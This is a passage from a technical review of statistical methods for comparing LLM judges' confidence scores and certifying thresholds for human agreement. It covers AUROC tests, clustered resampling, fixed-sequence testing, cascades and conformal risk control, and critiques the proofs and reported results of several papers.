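$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_0^2}{n_0}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.036}{5} + \frac{0.010}{3}} = 0.10$$

where $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ are the variances of the differences in each group. The lead is therefore only about one standard error. If the two scores had come from separate sets of eight verdicts, the standard error would have been 0.30. In practice eight verdicts are too few for this test, which relies on a normal approximation.

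The *bootstrap* replaces the formula with simulation. It draws items at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculates both AUROCs and their difference. The standard deviation of the differences over many repetitions estimates the standard error. The resampling must draw whole items, because drawing pairs would again wrongly treat the pairs as independent.

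In *pROC*, Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) describe a package for the R programming language that includes both methods. They found that the two tests agree closely. DeLong's is faster, but only the bootstrap works for partial AUROC in their package. The package draws 2,000 bootstrap samples by default, which they consider enough for one significant digit, and they recommend 10,000 for two.

They also show how much the correlation between areas matters. Using medical data, they compared an ROC curve with smoothed versions of itself. One version lowered the area by 5.1 percentage points (p = 0.0006). Another lowered it by only 1.5 points, but the evidence for that difference was stronger (p = 0.0000006) because its area was more closely correlated with the original area.

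Most published comparisons of judges' confidence scores lack such a test. Label probability and Bidirectional Preference Entropy, for example, had AUROCs of 0.741 and 0.744 on MT-Bench with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge. With 2,000 items, each has a standard error of about 0.012. Bidirectional Preference Entropy did lead in all twelve rows of Badshah and colleagues' main table, which would happen by chance once in 4,096 times if the rows were independent. But the four judges evaluated the same datasets, so the twelve rows are weaker evidence than twelve separate experiments would be.

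### Items that share a prompt or an annotator

Both DeLong's test and the ordinary bootstrap assume independent items. MT-Bench has 80 questions, so 2,000 comparisons from it use each question 25 times on average. A question that is hard for the judge may lead to errors in many of the comparisons that use it.

In the extreme case, 500 verdicts might consist of 100 prompts with five nearly identical comparisons each. The standard error in the first example would then be 0.056, more than twice the 0.025 that the usual formula gives. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* warns that the ordinary bootstrap can also give invalid intervals when several observations come from the same subject.

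The effect isn't always large. Bay, Glynn and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data*, simulated measurements grouped by person and family. In their first set of simulations, 95% intervals from DeLong's method contained the true value 93.8% of the time. But they drew each outcome independently, even within a family. Comparisons that share a prompt may also tend to have the same agreement label, which would make the problem worse.

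The remedy is to resample whole groups, so that drawing a prompt also draws all of its comparisons. If each annotator labelled many items and the results are meant to apply to new annotators, the researcher should resample annotators.

The choice of what to resample can greatly change the confidence interval, as Ding's study of repeated answers shows. Fifty-three people ran the same models with their own prompts, on overlapping sets of questions. For GPT-4.1-mini on competition mathematics, self-agreement correlated at 0.59 with whether the majority answer was correct. The 95% interval was 0.37 to 0.75 when Ding resampled people and then their questions, but 0.53 to 0.65 when resampling only questions.

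Jung and colleagues split each dataset at random into calibration items, which set the confidence thresholds, and test items. They did this 1,000 times to see how often the threshold achieved the target agreement. The repeated splits show how much the outcome depends on which items from that dataset set the threshold, but not how much it would change with a new dataset, because all the test sets come from the same items.

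For example, suppose a fixed confidence score has an AUROC of 0.70 on 2,000 verdicts, and humans agree with 75% of them. If each of 1,000 random splits tests 1,500 verdicts, the AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.007 across splits. Dividing by the square root of 1,000 gives an apparent standard error of 0.0002 for the average. But this average is nearly equal to the AUROC on all 2,000 verdicts, which has a standard error of 0.012. Rerunning the judge with different random seeds has a similar limitation because it measures only the judge's randomness.

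### Different judges make different errors

A difference between two judges' ranking losses or AUROC values can be hard to interpret even when it is well beyond chance, because the judges disagree with people on different items and each confidence score is therefore tested on a different set of errors. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about image classifiers and concludes that AUROC can be used to assess how well one model's confidence detects its errors, but not to compare models directly.

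In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) built an example in which a worse model gets a better AUROC. They trained a network to classify small photographs, then counted some of its least confident correct predictions as wrong without changing the confidence scores.

| Predictions changed to wrong, out of 10,000 | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC (%, lower is better) |
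|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.605 |

AUROC rises because nearly all correct predictions have higher confidence than the new errors. But the altered network is no more accurate than the original at any threshold. Ding and colleagues instead recommend AURC, which ranks the four versions correctly.

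*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) defends AUROC against this example. With enough such changes, AUROC reaches 1 and the model's confidence perfectly separates its errors from its correct predictions, which the paper regards as a real improvement in uncertainty estimation. The paper also finds no sign that less accurate models tend to have higher AUROC in practice. Across 523 image classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy.

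Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. The altered network's confidence identifies its own errors better, but the original is still the better choice of the two because it is at least as accurate at every coverage. The low correlation shows that weak models don't generally have higher AUROCs, but it doesn't make the AUROCs of two particular models comparable.

There is also a reason to expect better judges to have higher AUROCs. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) notes that how well confidence separates right from wrong answers depends heavily on task performance. A judge might get one noisy reading of which answer is better, pick the answer the reading favours, and use the size of the reading as its confidence. If the noise follows a bell curve and every item is equally hard, such a judge has an AUROC of 0.58 at 60% accuracy, 0.71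 at 75% and 0.86 at 90%, even though it uses its readings equally well in each case.

Psychologists use a measure called *meta-d′* to adjust for this. It calculates how well an ideal observer would have to tell the two alternatives apart to produce the observed confidence ratings, and compares that with how well the real observer tells them apart. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, points out that this doesn't work for open-ended questions, because they don't offer two alternatives. A pairwise judge does choose between two alternatives, so the measure could be useful there.

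Real models don't necessarily follow the ideal pattern. Of the four models Cacioli tested on trivia questions, the most accurate had the lowest AUROC (0.760) and the least accurate had the highest (0.847).

An earlier version of Cacioli's paper also shows how labelling errors can distort a comparison. Its automatic scorer often missed correct answers inside longer sentences. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Correcting this lowered Mistral's AUROC from 0.855 to 0.792 and moved the model from first place to third. The same could happen with judges if the program that extracts their verdicts from text fails more often on one judge's style than another's.

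### Estimators that change the verdict

The same judge can also make different errors under different confidence estimators, because some estimators change its verdicts. In Jung and colleagues' tests on AlpacaEval, Simulated Annotators raised GPT-3.5's agreement rate from 64.4% to 69.4%, so the agreement labels must have changed for at least 5% of items. GPT-3.5's AUROCs with label probability (0.581) and Simulated Annotators (0.632) were therefore computed on different agreement labels.

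Suppose, for example, that a new estimator leaves every confidence in the table above unchanged but corrects one verdict, so that six of the eight match people instead of five. The judge's accuracy improves by the same amount whichever verdict is corrected, but AUROC rises from 0.733 to 0.917 if it is the one at 0.85 and falls to 0.500 if it is the one at 0.55.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, describe the same problem for image classifiers. A confidence method that alters the classifier also changes which predictions are errors, so it can score better by adding errors that are easy to detect. Reporting accuracy next to AUROC makes this visible, but leaves readers to decide how to weigh the two. They therefore recommend AURC, which combines them. Traub and colleagues, including Jaeger, later proposed AUGRC as a replacement.

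For judges, one remedy is to measure every estimator's confidence in the same fixed set of verdicts. If the fixed verdict is A and the simulated annotators give A an average probability of 0.45, the confidence from Simulated Annotators is 0.45, even though that method would have picked B on its own. All the estimators then have the same agreement labels, so DeLong's test applies. The pROC package treats two curves as paired only if their labels are identical (R Documentation, *are.paired*).

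Fixing the verdicts isolates the quality of the ordering but ignores any improvement in the verdicts. To compare complete systems, a researcher should use each estimator's own verdicts and plot agreement against coverage on the same items. Ashukha and colleagues recommend plotting against the share of items set aside instead of the confidence threshold, because estimators use different scales. An item-level bootstrap still works if it recalculates each system's results from that system's own labels.

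AUGRC, the average share of all verdicts that the user keeps but people reject, gives a rough idea of what the comparison would show for GPT-3.5. Calculated from Jung and colleagues' figures, it falls from 0.159 with label probability to 0.125 with Simulated Annotators. If the agreement rate alone had risen, it would have fallen to 0.136. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from better verdicts, which AUROC doesn't measure.

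A researcher can't hold all the verdicts fixed in this way when comparing two different judges. They could limit the comparison of confidence scores to items where both judges gave the same verdict, but this would leave out many of the disputed items. For choosing between judges, plotting each judge's agreement with humans against coverage is more useful.

### Pooled datasets

Combining datasets can produce an AUROC that differs from the AUROC in each one. Suppose a judge's confidence is 0.9 for every verdict in one dataset, where people agree with 90% of its verdicts, and 0.7 for every verdict in another, where they agree with 60%. AUROC is 0.5 in each dataset because every pair within it is tied, but it is above 0.5 in the combined data because the dataset with higher confidence also has higher agreement.

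If each dataset has 100 items, pooling gives 150 agreed and 50 rejected verdicts, or 7,500 pairs. Of these, 3,600 have an agreed verdict from the first dataset and a rejected one from the second, so they are in the right order. Another 600 are in the wrong order, and the remaining 3,300 are tied. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (3,600 + 1,650)/7,500, or 0.70.

Pooling datasets can also hide how well confidence ranks verdicts within each one. Suppose people agree with half the verdicts in each of two equally large datasets. In the first, the accepted verdicts have a confidence of 0.95 and the rejected ones 0.90. In the second, the values are 0.60 and 0.55. AUROC is 1 in each dataset but only 0.75 in the combined one.

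Bay and colleagues' analysis of grouped data separates pairs within a group from pairs between groups. A pooled AUROC is the average of the within-group and between-group AUROCs, weighted by the number of pairs of each type. It is the right measure for someone whose items will come from both datasets in the same proportions and who will use one threshold for all of them. Someone who works with only one kind of item needs the AUROC for that kind. Even in a single benchmark with many sources, such as RewardBench, part of the AUROC may come from telling easy sources from hard ones.

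### Difficulty, ties and missing answers

A change in the agreement rate doesn't by itself change AUROC, but datasets with different agreement rates usually differ in difficulty too. The highest possible AUROC depends on how widely difficulty varies within a dataset and on how many annotators contribute to each label. For example, if people agree with half of a judge's verdicts with probability 0.95 and with the other half with probability 0.55, the highest possible AUROC is 0.77. If the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.70, it is 0.57, although people agree with 75% of the verdicts in both cases.

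Removing items that people labelled as ties can raise or lower AUROC. Suppose a judge must choose A or B on 100 items, and people labelled 20 of them as ties, so the judge can't agree with people on those 20. Of the other 80 items, half have high confidence and 90% agreement, and half have low confidence and 70% agreement. AUROC on these 80 items is 0.66. With the ties included, AUROC is 0.73 if the judge has low confidence on all of them, and 0.59 if it has high confidence on half and low confidence on the rest. AUROC without the ties therefore doesn't measure whether the judge is less confident when people see no clear winner.

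Missing confidence scores can also change the set of items. When Ding compared confidence signals on 50 science questions, the program could read a stated confidence for only 39 of them. Ding warns that the results for stated confidence aren't directly comparable with the others, which cover all 50. A fair comparison would use only the items that have every score and report how many items lack one.

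### What a report should state

- How many items there are, where they come from, and how many the researchers dropped because of ties, missing labels or unreadable answers.
- How many people labelled each item and how their answers became one label.
- The number of agreed and rejected verdicts for every combination of judge and estimator, and whether the estimators share the same verdicts.
- The formula for ranking loss, its treatment of tied confidence scores, and the share of pairs that are tied.
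- A confidence interval for each difference between estimators, and whether the resampling drew items, prompts or annotators.
- Results for each dataset before any pooled result.
- Agreement rates at several levels of coverage.

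## Does better ordering lead to stronger guarantees of human agreement?

Some users want a threshold that comes with a guarantee, such as at least 85% agreement among the verdicts they keep. In theory, better ordering lets them keep more verdicts but doesn't change how often the guarantee holds. Published coverage figures mostly fit this theory, but several published success rates don't.

### Certifying a threshold

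Jung and colleagues' procedure has two settings. The first, α, is the highest disagreement rate the user will accept among the verdicts kept. The second, δ, is the highest probability the user will accept of choosing a threshold that breaks this limit. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.10, at most one calibration set in ten should lead to a threshold with less than 85% agreement.

1. The user collects a calibration set of items with human labels, 500 in most of Jung and colleagues' tests, runs the judge on them, and records each verdict's confidence and agreement label.
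2. For a threshold λ, the user counts the n verdicts that reach it and the k of these that people reject.
3. The user calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate at λ:

$$\hat R^+(\lambda) = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

4. Starting from the strictest threshold, such as 0.999, the user certifies λ if the bound is at most α and moves on to the next lower threshold. At the first failure the user stops, and keeps the last certified threshold.

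The bound is the highest disagreement rate at which the probability of k or fewer rejections is at least δ. The fourth step is *fixed-sequence testing*, which Jung and colleagues take from Peter Bauer's 1991 paper on clinical trials.

The bound matters because the observed disagreement rate can be lower than the true rate by chance. Jung and colleagues also tried choosing the lowest threshold whose observed disagreement was below α. On TL;DR, with a target of 90% agreement, this method reached the target in only 48% to 79% of runs, depending on the judge.

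### Errors at the top are expensive

The table shows how many verdicts a threshold must keep to pass with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.10.

| Rejected verdicts | Verdicts needed | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 100% |
| 1 | 25 | 96% |
| 2 | 34 | 94% |
| 3 | 43 | 93% |
| 10 | 100 | 90% |

If the strictest threshold keeps 15 verdicts and people reject one of them, the bound is 24% and the procedure stops without certifying anything. One rejection among 100 verdicts would have little effect on the bound.

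The starting threshold fails if too few verdicts reach it, even if people agree with all of them. For example, if five verdicts reach 0.999 and people agree with all five, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is still 37%. The user therefore needs a starting threshold that keeps enough verdicts. They can choose it with a separate set of unlabelled items, because calculating confidence doesn't require human labels.

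Scores X and Y from the earlier example both have an AUROC of 0.75, but they let the user keep very different shares of the verdicts. X ranks a block of rejected verdicts, 5% of the total, above everything else, so the procedure stops at once and the user keeps none. Y ranks a large block of agreed verdicts first, so with 500 calibration items and a target of 85%, the user would typically keep about 63%.

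X would do much better if the test started at 50% coverage, where its agreement rate is 90%. It would pass easily there, and the test would typically continue to about 91% coverage. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with several starting points, each tested at δ divided by the number of starts. Two starts raise the minimum from 15 faultless verdicts to 19, and twenty starts raise it to 33. That is a small added requirement if the top of the ranking might be bad.

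### The guarantee doesn't need monotonicity

Jin and colleagues present monotonicity as an assumption behind the guarantee and call reliance on it a "structural vulnerability". Jung and colleagues also justify fixed-sequence testing by saying that disagreement tends to rise as the threshold falls. But the standard argument for the test doesn't use this trend.

The user must fix the list of thresholds and their order before looking at the calibration set. A threshold is bad if its true disagreement rate is above α. Because the procedure stops at any failure, the user can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list is certified. The chance of that is at most δ, so the chance of ending up with any bad threshold is also at most δ, however the agreement rate varies further down the list.

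Angelopoulos and colleagues state that any order is valid for any measure of risk, monotone or not, if the user fixes the order without the calibration data. A poor order reduces only statistical power, which here means coverage. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) gives the same proof for risks that aren't monotone.

Jung and colleagues leave this argument out of their proof. They show that the bound holds with probability 1 − δ for one fixed threshold, then apply it to the threshold that the procedure selected, which doesn't follow by itself. If ten separate groups of verdicts each had a disagreement rate just above the limit and a 10% chance of passing, at least one would pass 65% of the time. The procedure prevents this by stopping at the first failure. Jin and colleagues reprint the proof with the same gap. The theorem is still correct, and neither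 version of the proof uses monotonicity.

The guarantee still requires the calibration items to be independent draws from the same source as the items the judge will see later. The confidence estimator must also be fixed before calibration. A network trained on the calibration items would rank them better than it ranks new items, and the bound would be too low. Jin and colleagues avoid this by training on additional examples.

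### Cascades and shortlists

The guarantee is less secure when several judges work in sequence. Jung and colleagues calibrate the first judge, then calibrate the second on the calibration items the first declines, and so on. With three judges, each is allowed a third of the risk δ. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it can exceed α only if at least one judge's rate does. The three judges' risks of exceeding α add up to at most δ.

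Splitting δ across the judges makes each test stricter. With δ = 0.10 and three judges, a threshold with no rejections needs 21 verdicts to pass instead of 15, and a threshold with one rejection needs 33 instead of 25.

This proof has a gap because the first judge's threshold depends on the calibration labels and determines which items the second judge gets. The second judge's first bad threshold is therefore not fixed in advance. Suppose the first judge's test stops because people happened to reject unusually many of its verdicts in the next band of confidence. The items in that band go to the second judge. If they are hard for that judge too, its calibration items are harder than the ones it will get later, and its bound is conservative. If they are easy for it, its bound is too optimistic. The effect is probably small, and a user can remove it by calibrating each judge on separate items.

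Monotonicity does matter for the two-stage method of Li and colleagues, in which the judge first draws up a shortlist. They prove, without assuming monotonicity, that the second stage controls errors on items whose shortlist contains the answer people prefer. To extend this guarantee to the final verdict, they assume that shortlists omit the preferred answer less often as the second-stage threshold rises. Without this assumption, the verdicts a user keeps could be the ones whose shortlists are most likely to omit it.

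Li and colleagues also use the same calibration items to set both the shortlist's length and the threshold. Their 90% guarantee for the shortlist is an average over calibration sets, so a particular set could give a shortlist that falls a little short of 90%.

### Training a score to rank verdicts

If ordering affects coverage, training a score to order verdicts well should improve coverage. Jin and colleagues train a network that takes the 155 probabilities from the judge's prompts, passes them through hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, and returns a confidence between 0 and 1. Each input is the probability that the first answer is better, so the network has to learn that values near 0 and near 1 can both mean high confidence.

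For each dataset, they generate about 3,000 extra training examples and draw the 5,000 training pairs from them. Plain training minimises the smooth ranking loss with no margin. Their own method also adjusts the margin γ, by minimising

$$\text{smooth ranking loss at } \gamma \;+\; \beta\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_l \lVert W_l\rVert_F^2}}{\gamma}$$

Here $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer l, $\lVert W_l\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and β is 0.0001. A larger margin lowers the second term but raises the first, because more pairs fall short of the margin. Training alternates between updating the weights with γ fixed and choosing the best γ for the current weights.

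The table gives ranking loss for Simulated Annotators, plain training and margin training, in that order.

| Judge | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.418, 0.387, 0.339 | 0.399, 0.384, 0.329 | 0.323, 0.282, 0.274 | 0.403, 0.397, 0.357 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.413, 0.387, 0.330 | 0.391, 0.377, 0.331 | 0.338, 0.296, 0.266 | 0.398, 0.391, 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.387, 0.335, 0.285 | 0.363, 0.366, 0.312 | 0.270, 0.257, 0.225 | 0.393, 0.364, 0.320 |
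| Llama3-70B | 0.384, 0.324, 0.278 | 0.357, 0.360, 0.309 | 0.265, 0.249, 0.217 | 0.392, 0.358, 0.314 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.392, 0.337, 0.271 | 0.368, 0.348, 0.281 | 0.247, 0.244, 0.208 | 0.361, 0.338, 0.279 |

Margin training has the lowest loss in all 20 cases. On average, plain training lowers the loss by 0.024 compared with Simulated Annotators, and margin training lowers it by a further 0.045. The gains in the AUROC column are similar, at 0.023 and 0.041, so the discrepancies between the two columns don't explain the result.

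About a third of the improvement therefore comes from plain training and two thirds from the margin method. The gain from plain training reflects more than the value of labels, because the trained network also uses 155 prompts per item, while Simulated Annotators uses five. A simple average of the 155 probabilities would have separated the effect of the labels from the effect of the extra prompts, but Jin and colleagues don't report one.

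It is also unclear whether the margin itself produces the other two thirds. If the weights have a total norm of 10 and a typical pair is tied, the objective is lowest at a margin of about 0.014. The smooth loss changes over gaps of about 0.1, so such a small margin should barely alter the training. But the second term also penalises large weights, and at this margin it would shrink them about seven times as strongly as the ordinary weight decay that both networks use. The description doesn't say whether the weights are trained on that term too. If they are, much of the gain could come from stronger regularisation.

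The one ablation varies β, with Mistral-7B as the judge, and so changes the margin and the penalty together.

| β | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain training) | 0.387 | 0.384 | 0.282 | 0.397 |
| 0.00001 | 0.365 | 0.345 | 0.279 | 0.369 |
| 0.0001 | 0.339 | 0.329 | 0.274 | 0.357 |
| 0.001 | 0.343 | 0.330 | 0.271 | 0.362 |
| 0.01 | 0.394 | 0.376 | 0.299 | 0.403 |

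With β = 0.01, the loss is worse than with plain training on three of the four datasets. The values for β = 0.0001 are identical to the main results, so Jin and colleagues seem to have compared settings on the test data. This probably makes the method look only slightly better than it is, since β = 0.001 does almost as well. Testing a fixed margin without the penalty, or the penalty without a margin, would show which of the two helps.

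### The learning bound

Jin and colleagues derive their objective from a bound on the ranking loss for new pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ′,

$$\text{expected loss} \le \text{margin loss on training pairs} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\Phi + \ln(3m/\delta')}{\gamma^2 (m-1)}}\right)$$

$$\Phi = n^2 h \ln(nh)\ \prod_l \lVert W_l\rVert_2^2\ \sum_l \frac{\lVert W_l\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_l\rVert_2^2}$$

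Here m is the number of training pairs, n is the number of layers in the network, h is the width of each layer, and $\lVert W_l\rVert_2$ is the spectral norm of layer l, which is the most that layer can stretch an input. A larger γ shrinks the second term but raises the first, which is the trade-off behind the adaptive margin.

The bound is too large to guarantee anything. For three layers of width 64, 5,000 pairs and spectral norms of 1, each ratio in the sum is at least 1, so Φ is at least 9 × 64 × ln(192) × 3, or about 9,100. Even at γ = 1, the largest margin possible for scores between 0 and 1, the second term is then about 1.35, while a ranking loss cannot exceed 1. At γ = 0.1, bringing the term down to 0.1 would take about 90 million pairs. Both figures leave out the constant hidden by the O, which in the proof multiplies the term by about 80.

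The bound also assumes that the pairs are independent. If 5,000 pairs come from 3,000 examples, each example appears in more than three pairs on average. With a 70% agreement rate, the 900 verdicts that humans reject could form at most 900 pairs that share no examples.

The training objective doesn't minimise the bound itself, because it drops the product of spectral norms and replaces Φ with a simpler measure of the weights. The bound is best seen as motivation for the training method, which should be judged by its test results. The guarantee of human agreement doesn't depend on the bound, because fixed-sequence testing works with any score that is fixed before calibration.

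### Coverage and success in practice

All three studies measure success over 1,000 random splits into calibration and test items. A run succeeds if agreement on the kept test items reaches the target. With δ = 0.10, at least about 90% of runs should succeed.

Jung and colleagues got almost exactly that with a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Data | Target agreement | Success | Coverage |
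|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 90.8% | 55.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 91.0% | 63.2% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 90.2% | 42.6% |

Their other tests fit the theory well. Going from one simulated annotator to five raised coverage on Chatbot Arena from 60.9% to 63.2%, at more than four times the cost, while success stayed between 90% and 91%. Replacing GPT-4 with a weaker model lowered coverage from 77.6% to 68.3% at a target of 80%, and success again barely changed. Calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others gave 55.4% coverage and 91.0% success at the 85% target.

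The results from Jin and colleagues are much less regular. They set a target of 85% throughout and used 500 calibration items and two cascades. One cascade runs from Llama3-8B through Qwen2.5-72B to GPT-OSS-120B, and the other from Mistral-7B through Llama3-70B to GPT-OSS-120B. The table gives success percentages, with coverage percentages in brackets.

| First judge | Data | Label probability | Simulated Annotators | Plain training | Margin training |
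|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | AlpacaEval | 86.9 (37.6) | 90.8 (34.1) | 93.4 (34.6) | 94.8 (38.4) |
| Llama3-8B | HH-RLHF | 0.0 (58.6) | 46.9 (31.0) | 37.9 (32.7) | 51.6 (36.9) |
| Llama3-8B | Chatbot Arena | 87.1 (56.2) | 90.2 (51.8) | 90.8 (52.4) | 92.7 (56.4) |
| Llama3-8B | TL;DR | 74.9 (43.8) | 73.6 (45.8) | 75.4 (43.5) | 79.2 (47.6) |
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval | 64.7 (54.5) | 72.8 (52.6) | 75.7 (52.0) | 82.1 (54.5) |
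| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 0.0 (72.3) | 37.0 (42.5) | 33.4 (41.3) | 42.8 (47.2) |
| Mistral-7B | Chatbot Arena | 72.3 (83.6) | 74.0 (84.8) | 74.4 (84.8) | 77.9 (85.2) |
| Mistral-7B | TL;DR | 59.6 (55.4) | 59.0 (58.9) | 60.5 (57.3) | 64.3 (58.9) |

Compared with Simulated Annotators, margin training raises coverage by 3 points on average and success by 5. The theory predicts the gain in coverage but not the gain in success, because success should be near 90% or above in every column. Margin training reaches that level in only two of the eight rows.

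The extra coverage also requires 3,000 labelled training examples, which could have gone into the calibration set instead. If a threshold keeps 60% of 500 calibration items, it needs an observed agreement of 88% to certify 85%. With 3,500 items it would need only 86%, so the user could set a lower threshold without improving the confidence score. Jin and colleagues don't compare these two uses of the labels.

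Li and colleagues report the widest gap, for judges choosing the best of ten answers with a target of 81%. These are the ranges over six judges, four datasets and several confidence scores.

| Method | Success | Coverage | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage | 47–79% | 20–58% | 74–86% |
| Two-stage | 90–97% | 33–72% | 82–90% |

For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, single-stage success fell from 82% with five answers to 50% with twenty, while two-stage success stayed at 91% or higher. Cascades show a similar gap, with 60% to 69% success for single-stage selection and 91% to 94% for two-stage. Li and colleagues attribute the lower single-stage success to the loss of monotonicity, but that should have reduced coverage without affecting success.

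### Possible reasons for the shortfalls

Part of the gap comes from finite test sets. The guarantee concerns the true agreement rate, and a threshold with a true rate of 86% can easily have an observed rate of 84% on a test set. If the procedure stops right at its limit and the calibration and test sets are the same size, a nominal success rate of 90% becomes an observed rate of roughly 82%. Li and colleagues split their data in half, so the 82% figure applies to them. Jung and colleagues had about 4,700 test items and 500 calibration items on Chatbot Arena, so their figure would be about 89%.

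Splitting a single pool into calibration and test halves doesn't lower these figures further. If the calibration half happens to be easy, the test half is hard, but the figures already account for this chance error.

Cascades should raise the success rate, since each judge gets only part of δ. Dependence between the judges' thresholds could lower it, but hardly by 40 points.

Runs that keep no judgements may matter more. They make no errors, so they don't break the guarantee. But Jung and colleagues list a method with 0% coverage as having 0% success, which suggests they count such runs as failures. If Jin and colleagues do the same, a badly ordered score would lower the success rate when no threshold could be certified. This might explain some of the results on HH-RLHF, but it can't explain the single-stage results of Li and colleagues, where coverage varies by only two to four points between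 splits.

The code may also handle the start of the sequence differently from the text. The threshold lists of Li and colleagues begin at 0.99, which few verdicts reach when there are ten answers. The algorithm as written would often stop there without certifying any threshold, yet they report substantial coverage. If the code skips failing thresholds until one passes, it has many chances to certify a bad one, and a score with errors among its highest-scored verdicts would then reduce success as well as coverage.

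None of this explains the result for label probability on HH-RLHF, where the first cascade kept 58.6% of items and failed in every run. Certifying that coverage would require at least 88% agreement on about 293 calibration verdicts. If the calibration and test items were random splits of the same data, agreement on the test items couldn't then fall below 85% every time. Either the two sets must have differed in some way, or the procedure wasn't the one described.

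The success rates Li and colleagues report also conflict with their own averages. For Llama-3-8B on TL;DR, single-stage agreement has a mean of 77% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points over the splits. By Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the share of splits at least t points above the mean is at most s²/(s² + t²), where s is the standard deviation. The target of 81% is 4 points above the mean, so at most 25% of splits can reach it, but the reported success rate is 53.8%. For two-stage selection with Qwen2.5-72B, the reported rate is too low. Agreement averages 88% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so by the same inequality at least 97% of splits must reach 81%, but the reported rate is 95.8%.

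The two-stage method has an easier task than its 81% target suggests. That target is the product of 90% for the shortlist and 90% for the final choice. But among verdicts that pass a second-stage threshold of 0.6, Qwen2.5-72B's shortlists on TL;DR miss the preferred answer only 1.3% of the time. The real minimum is therefore nearer 89%, close to the observed average of 88%.

It is harder to explain why the two-stage method also keeps more items. One of its scores is the gap between the two answers with the highest average probability. Those two are always on the shortlist, because it is chosen by average probability. As Li and colleagues define this score, both methods therefore give every item the same verdict and confidence, and only the threshold can differ. Yet for Llama-3-8B on TL;DR, the single-stage method keeps 31% of items with 78% agreement, and the two-stage method keeps 39% with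 84%. If only the threshold differed, the additional 8% of items would need an agreement rate of 107%, which is impossible. The experiments must have differed from the description, perhaps by rescaling the probabilities within the shortlist.

Even in the results of Jung and colleagues, the reported agreement looks too low for the procedure they describe. With one simulated annotator, their cascade covers 60.9% of Chatbot Arena, or about 305 of 500 calibration items. At that coverage, a single judge could certify 85% agreement only if it disagreed with humans on at most 37 items, which is 88% agreement, and a cascade has to meet a stricter test. Agreement on the test items should therefore average about 88%. They report 85.2%, although 90.3% of runs reached 85%. Either the reported figure isn't a plain average or the code is less strict than the procedure in the paper.

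### A guarantee that holds on average

SCOPE, the method of Badshah and colleagues, offers a weaker kind of guarantee. It aims to keep the disagreement rate among accepted verdicts at or below α on average over calibration sets, without limiting how often a particular calibration set leads to a worse threshold. The rule for a threshold that keeps n calibration verdicts, of which people reject k, is

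$$k \le \alpha n - 1$$

With α = 0.15, seven verdicts are enough to pass if people reject none, and 14 are enough if they reject one. The binomial bound needs 15 and 25. SCOPE also takes the loosest threshold that satisfies the rule, even if stricter ones fail, so a few errors at the top have little effect. Score X would keep about 94% of verdicts under SCOPE, but it keeps none under a fixed sequence of tests starting at the top.

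In their main tests with α = 0.10, Badshah and colleagues found average disagreement of 0.097 to 0.099 for all four judges on all three datasets. Coverage ranged from 25% for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench to 98% for Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench. Because the averages were so close to the 0.10 limit, disagreement probably exceeded it on some splits, which this guarantee allows.

The proof has a more serious gap than the one in fixed-sequence testing. Badshah and colleagues treat the new item as interchangeable with the calibration items after choosing the threshold, even though they chose it using only the calibration items. Suppose a confidence score is uninformative, and people disagree with 30% of verdicts at every confidence level. In about 3% of calibration sets, people will agree with all ten of the most confident verdicts, which is enough to pass with α = 0.10. New verdicts above that threshold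 still have a 30% disagreement rate, as do those above any other threshold that passes by luck. The average disagreement rate among accepted verdicts is therefore 30%, three times the limit.

Conformal risk control, the method that SCOPE adapts, normally avoids this problem by requiring a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. SCOPE's loss goes up with each rejected verdict and down with each agreed one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee "can fail arbitrarily badly" for losses that can move in both directions.

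More data reduces the amount by which the loss can exceed its target. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that with m candidate thresholds and n calibration items, this excess is of the order of √(ln m / n). For 100 thresholds and 1,000 items, that is about 0.07, ignoring any constant factor. This figure applies to the loss averaged over all items, so the excess among accepted verdicts can be much larger when coverage is low. The guarantee is more reliable when the score is informative and coverage is high, as with most of the scores that Badshah and colleagues tested.
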